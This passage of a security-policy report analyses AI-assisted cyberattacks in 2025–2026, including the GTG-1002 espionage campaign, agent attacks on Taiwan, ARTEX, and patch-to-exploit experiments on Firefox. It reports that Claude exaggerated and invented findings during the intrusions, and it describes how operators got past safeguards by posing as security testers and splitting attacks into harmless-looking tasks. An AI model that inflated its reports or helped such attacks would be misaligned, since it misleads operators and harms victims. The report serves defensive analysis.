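provided d is less than H. For Mythos Preview, H was about 4.7 months if we count up to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If fixes took one month, defenders would have fixed 79% of the flaws by then, and if they took three months, only 36%. With half the head start, the first figure would fall to 57% and the second to zero. The real rates are unknown, but a shorter lag hurts organisations that are slow to install fixes much more than quick ones.

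Most of the flaws that Glasswing's partners had found were still unpatched in May, and many new flaws were still coming to light five months later. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had started calling "Black October", some of them in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. He expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

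That could mean the head start was too short, or that defenders were finally dealing with old flaws. Lambert leans toward the second. He thinks more people and money are going into repairing software, and takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. To measure what the restrictions achieved, we would need to know how many of the October flaws attackers would have found in April if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone.

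In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking skill away from malicious users. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, that organisations needed to prepare. His case is fairly strong for finding flaws, where Mythos Preview's advantage over other models was less clear, but weaker for building exploits. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when he wrote, couldn't achieve code execution on any of the ExploitBench flaws, so the restrictions kept that skill scarce for another two months. His advice to prepare holds either way, because organisations have to repair their systems whether the skill spreads in June or in August.

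The head start was also uneven. Glasswing included only about 200 organisations, even after Anthropic extended it. If a partner fixes a flaw in a popular browser, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a small hospital with a badly configured server gained nothing from the programme unless somebody examined that server. For such defenders, an open-weight model may be the first chance to use these hacking skills themselves. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending their data to a developer.

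### Stopping before a release

Since skill arrives with each new model, developers can also slow down before they release one. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. The public didn't wait long, since OpenAI released Astra in September, but the company could examine the new skill before customers had it.

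Developers of open-weight models have used shorter pauses. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for such a delay. By the formula above, two weeks is too short to protect anyone whose fixes take longer, but it does leave time to test how dangerous the model is. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the service opened and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

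Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer hold anything back, even if it discovers a dangerous skill a week later.

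## How soon do attackers use new capabilities?

A hacking skill becomes available when people who would misuse it can get a model that has it. They may not use it until later, and the public usually finds out later still. If a model comes out on date A, attackers first use it on date U, and somebody first reports this publicly on date P, then

P − A = (U − A) + (P − U)

The first part is how long attackers take to adopt the model, and the second is how long investigators take to find out and publish. P is usually clear. U is often just the earliest date investigators could trace, and A is unknown if investigators can't tell which model the attackers used.

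How soon attackers use a new capability also depends on who they are. In April 2026, only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview to build exploits, while anyone with enough computing power could use GLM-5.3 for similar work from late August. Closed models on general sale have safeguards that an attacker must first get around. Accidents during testing, such as a model's July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, don't count as use by attackers.

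### Espionage through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

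The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The estimate doesn't measure how much the result depended on Claude. The human review may have mattered a great deal, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. The operators had to check everything it reported, including passwords that didn't work.

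The campaign also suggests that notes can replace learning on the job well enough for a few real intrusions. Claude learned nothing permanently, but it kept files of the services, passwords and data it had found, and the group's own software tracked the state of each attack. Operations could therefore continue over several days without a person having to reconstruct what had happened.

Outsiders have had little chance to check this account because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for. AI CERTs, a training company, mentions researchers who urge caution because there has been little independent validation. Anthropic also benefits if people believe its models are powerful, although it would be unusual to advertise a model by admitting that spies had used it.

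Anthropic did not say which Claude model the group used. The newest at the time was Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and the first Claude 4 models had come out in May. If the group used one of these, it started using the model within four months of its release, or within one month if it was Opus 4.1.

Other attackers used AI agents in similar ways. Trend Micro, a security company, found that one group compromised six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026, using an AI agent at every stage from the first break-in onward. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, these operations included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. Anthropic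 concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users were distinguished more by how well they organised the AI's work than by their own technical skill. This suggests U depends partly on when somebody builds a good scaffold, which may be long after the model comes out.

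### The attack on Taiwan

In July 2026, hackers used a team of AI agents against government agencies in Taiwan. Dream, an Israeli security company, described the campaign on August 12 without naming the country, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry said the next day that the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents.

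Dream found 1,395 of the attackers' files in an online archive. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. The agents also scanned the nuclear safety agency and gathered information on at least seven energy companies.

Up to eight agents worked at the same time. When one method failed, they switched to another or searched online for alternatives. So a model can change its approach during an attack without updating its weights, though a failed login is much easier to get past than a security team that is watching and responding. The agents got in through familiar mistakes, such as passwords based on employees' ID numbers. They also used AI to look for unknown flaws, but nothing they found led to a confirmed exploit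 on the real systems.

Headlines called the attack fully autonomous and open source. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, told Reuters that a capable person must still have chosen the target and set the objective. The open-source part was the scaffold, two programs called Hermes and OpenClaw, which can run different companies' models. TechRadar mentions eight open-source AI models, but it seems to have mistaken the eight agents for models. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that the model is unknown, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight model.

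If they did, GLM-5.2 is one candidate. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) dates its release to mid-June, so the delay would be about a month. But the weaknesses were so simple that an older model could probably have found them too.

In November, investigators did identify the developer of the main models used in another campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reports that the security company CloudSEK found an exposed server belonging to the group Silent Lynx. An operator had used the AI agent Hermes, mainly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to explore networks, collect data and erase traces of the intrusion. Without the models' version numbers, we can't tell how long after their release the operator used them.

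Dream and CloudSEK learned about the agents from files that the attackers left exposed. Anthropic can watch how people use Claude, but nobody can do the same for a model running on an attacker's own machines. The known cases therefore overrepresent attackers who use closed models and careless attackers who use open-weight ones. Attackers may start using an open-weight model well before the first known case.

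### A tool that spread within weeks

Much of the activity in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, an open-source program for AI-assisted penetration testing. ARTEX is a scaffold, so it relies on an AI model for its reasoning. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that ARTEX came out in July and that the FBI has traced malicious use to at least August. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub on October 8, but copies continued to spread. Data collected between June 1 and November 24 contained 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after October 8. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

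Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in an attack through the software company ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike attributed another campaign to a group based in China. In that campaign, attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, a success rate below 5%.

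On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed this largely to the spread of tools like ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or access to closed models from illegal resellers. The NCSC named the tools but no models. Among recent open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months old in September, GLM-5.2 about three months old, and GLM-5.3 had just come out.

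The NCSC said the tools work quickly, search exhaustively and learn instantly from their failures. A model with frozen weights can learn from its failures within its context. The agency also said the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect. This agrees with Irregular's tests, in which three successive OpenAI models got no better at avoiding detection.

Noisy attacks can still be hard to recognise. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that ordinary logs of the Taiwan attack would look like a routine security scan. The sequence of actions across several systems revealed the attack.

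The FBI followed with a warning on December 5. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the bureau as dating the campaigns to "at least October 2026". They had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. The FBI didn't name the attackers or the agencies they had attacked, or say how many attacks there had been. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins.

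Official warnings are sometimes based on what available models can do, not on attacks that used them. On December 1, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. OpenAI had published the system card for the newer model two weeks earlier. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Because the warning was based on test results, it is not evidence that anyone had used the models in an attack.

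### How long the delays were

The table puts the dates together. It uses the release of the scaffold for ARTEX, because investigators haven't said which models its users chose.

| Case | Model | Available | First known use | Months between | First public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Claude, version unknown | May–August 2025, if a recent model | By mid-September 2025 | 1–4 | November 2025 |
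| Taiwan | Unknown | Mid-June 2026, if GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 1 | August 2026 |
| ARTEX attacks | Unknown | July 2026 (scaffold) | August 2026 | About 1 | By early October 2026 |
| Silent Lynx | Mainly DeepSeek, version unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | November 2026 |
| Rise seen by the NCSC | Cheap open models and resold closed ones | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown | November 2026 |
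| Campaigns in the FBI's warning | Unknown | Unknown | October 2026 or earlier | Unknown | December 2026 |

In the first three cases, attackers used new capabilities one to four months after those became available, if the guesses about the models are right. The public heard about it another one to two months later. The total delay, P − A, was two to six months. Three cases are too few for a reliable average, and they leave out attackers who waited longer or haven't been caught.

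### What is within reach: the patch gap

Controlled experiments can show what attackers could do before there is any evidence that they have done it. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla publishes fixes in the code before it sends them to users in an update. A fix can show where the flaw is while users still have the flawed version.

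Suppose a fix takes g days to reach a user and an attacker needs x days to turn it into an exploit. The user is exposed for

max(0, g − x)

days. If g is seven days and the attacker needs two weeks, the user is never exposed. If the attacker needs two days, the user is exposed for five, and if the attacker needs 12 hours, for six and a half. A model that only speeds up work that experts could already do can therefore create a danger that wasn't there before.

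*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. In each case, the victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. None of the companies providing access to the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

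The $1,000 excludes startup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, which averages more than $16,000 for each of six versions. An attacker starting from nothing might pay far more than $1,000 for the first exploit and much less for later ones, especially if somebody shares the setup.

Attacks on the most recent versions needed not only the published fixes but also a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on attacks against Google's Chrome, but those failed.

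Anthropic's earlier *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (an N-day is a flaw that is already public) reports that the closed model Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into exploits that could run code. GLM-5.3's six out of six isn't necessarily a better result, because its attacks had a different goal and an attacker needs only one useful fix per version. If each fix had an independent 8-in-18 chance of leading to an exploit, a version with five fixes would have a 95% chance of yielding at least one.

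Mythos Preview also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though the Windows source code is private. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on this task, but they expect the threat to grow.

About three weeks separated GLM-5.3's release from the first Firefox version in the experiment. This shows only how soon the capability was available, because the researchers attacked their own machines. A criminal would also have to get people to visit the malicious page. The researchers recommend that developers keep fixes private until an update is ready and send updates sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that may still be too slow if an exploit takes less than two days to develop.

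### Do attackers need new flaws?

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting, and it thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. CISA also found that the tools had changed the pace of attacks but not the methods. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

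Security analyst Adrian Sanabria had explained in September why this might happen. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), he argues that opportunistic criminals want easy money and do extra work only if they have to. They can still break into plenty of companies through years-old flaws, so they have little reason to have a model find new ones. He hadn't yet seen a rise in attacks using flaws unknown to the software's maker.

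If he is right, the most impressive gains in the tests may have little effect on ordinary crime for some time, because criminals who find enough poorly protected systems don't need better ways to break in. Spies after one well-protected target have more reason to want new exploits, but they are also harder to catch.

But Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job, and cost is one of the things he thinks may be holding them back. An attack with a chance p of success and a payoff of V is worth trying if its cost, c, is low enough:

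pV > c

If p is 5% and each attempt costs $85, AISI's price for running a Claude Opus model through a simulated attack, V has to be more than $1,700. At $1.19 per attempt, the price for DeepSeek V4-Pro, V only has to be more than about $24. The cheaper model is less skilled, but even if its chance of success were 1%, V would only have to be more than $119. The calculation leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of arrest, but it shows how falling prices could make many small organisations worth attacking even if the best models stopped improving.

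Familiar attacks can do new harm. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made this point on November 3. He said the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on a huge scale. For example, a company may have survived for years with a forgotten password on an old server because no attacker had the time to look for it.

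### How much of an attack was due to AI?

Investigators who find AI tools on an attacker's machine may not know how the attacker used them. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an October campaign that took control of 25 servers in four countries. The attackers had installed Claude Code and set up an AI hacking platform. They also had a custom exploit and about 40 scripts. Dream calls this "some evidence" of AI assistance, which is fair, since the AI tools could have written all of that code or none of it. Dream sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in AI attacks getting attention.

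Identifying the attackers can be just as hard. In the Taiwan case, the operators' notes used the simplified Chinese characters that are standard in mainland China. The stolen files used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, but that only helps identify the victim. Dream didn't attribute the attack to any particular group or to the Chinese government. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

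Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and, judging by public events, little seemed to have changed, although some people had predicted a disaster if criminals got such a model.

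After October's surge in critical vulnerabilities, Lambert wrote on October 30 that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period, and he thought little separated technology companies having to work extra hard on security from public infrastructure failing. He also used the Firefox experiment to argue that several things have to go right for an attacker before an exploit does harm.

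His first verdict probably came too soon. If attacks with a new model take two to six months to become public, the first reports of attacks with GLM-5.3 would appear between late October 2026 and late February 2027. The large number of vulnerabilities isn't conclusive either, since defenders may have found many of them first.

A large theft is also weak evidence about AI unless investigators can show how the thieves used AI. In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert mentions the case but considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator of new harm, because hackers had long been stealing cryptocurrency.

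### Why did attacks rise in the autumn?

The rise since September could be due to new models, cheaper access or better reporting, and the evidence for each would differ. If the new models' skill is the main cause, attackers should be using new flaws or breaking into targets that used to be too hard. If cheaper access is the main cause, the same kinds of attack should reach many more organisations. If only the reporting has improved, investigators who look back at the months before September should find just as many attacks.

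New models would explain the timing of the rise the NCSC saw, which came just after GLM-5.3's weights were released at the end of August. But that model improved most at building exploits, and the attacks mostly used old weaknesses that didn't require that skill. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has linked the rise to GLM-5.3 or any other particular model.

Cheaper access fits both the timing and the kind of attack, and it is also the NCSC's explanation if access includes ready-made tools. ARTEX came out in July, attackers had it by August, and the campaigns that followed tried familiar methods on hundreds or thousands of organisations. But the tools can't be the whole explanation, because The Hacker News reported in September 2025 that attackers were misusing HexStrike, a similar program, and no comparable rise followed. Perhaps the models cheap enough for such attacks in 2025 weren't yet good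 enough to run them. If so, earlier releases made the attacks possible, and the tools and low prices determined when they became common.

Better reporting probably explains some of the cluster of warnings in November and December. Once the FBI had described ARTEX and how to recognise it, more organisations would have noticed it in their logs. Official assessments also changed quickly. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, British experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

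These statements may not conflict, because attacks on old weaknesses can increase while attacks on newly found ones don't. But they suggest that the agencies took two months or more to recognise the change. Better reporting is unlikely to explain all of the rise, since CISA was responding to actual incidents and ARTEX didn't exist before the summer. Counting AI-assisted attacks the same way before and after September would show how much of the rise is real, but neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published such a count.

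The same delay applies to the newest models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and Ament and colleagues thought, based on early tests, that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting the patch gap. If its misuse follows the earlier pattern, the first public reports will appear between January and May 2027, so the lack of reports by early December is no reason to think that attackers have ignored it.
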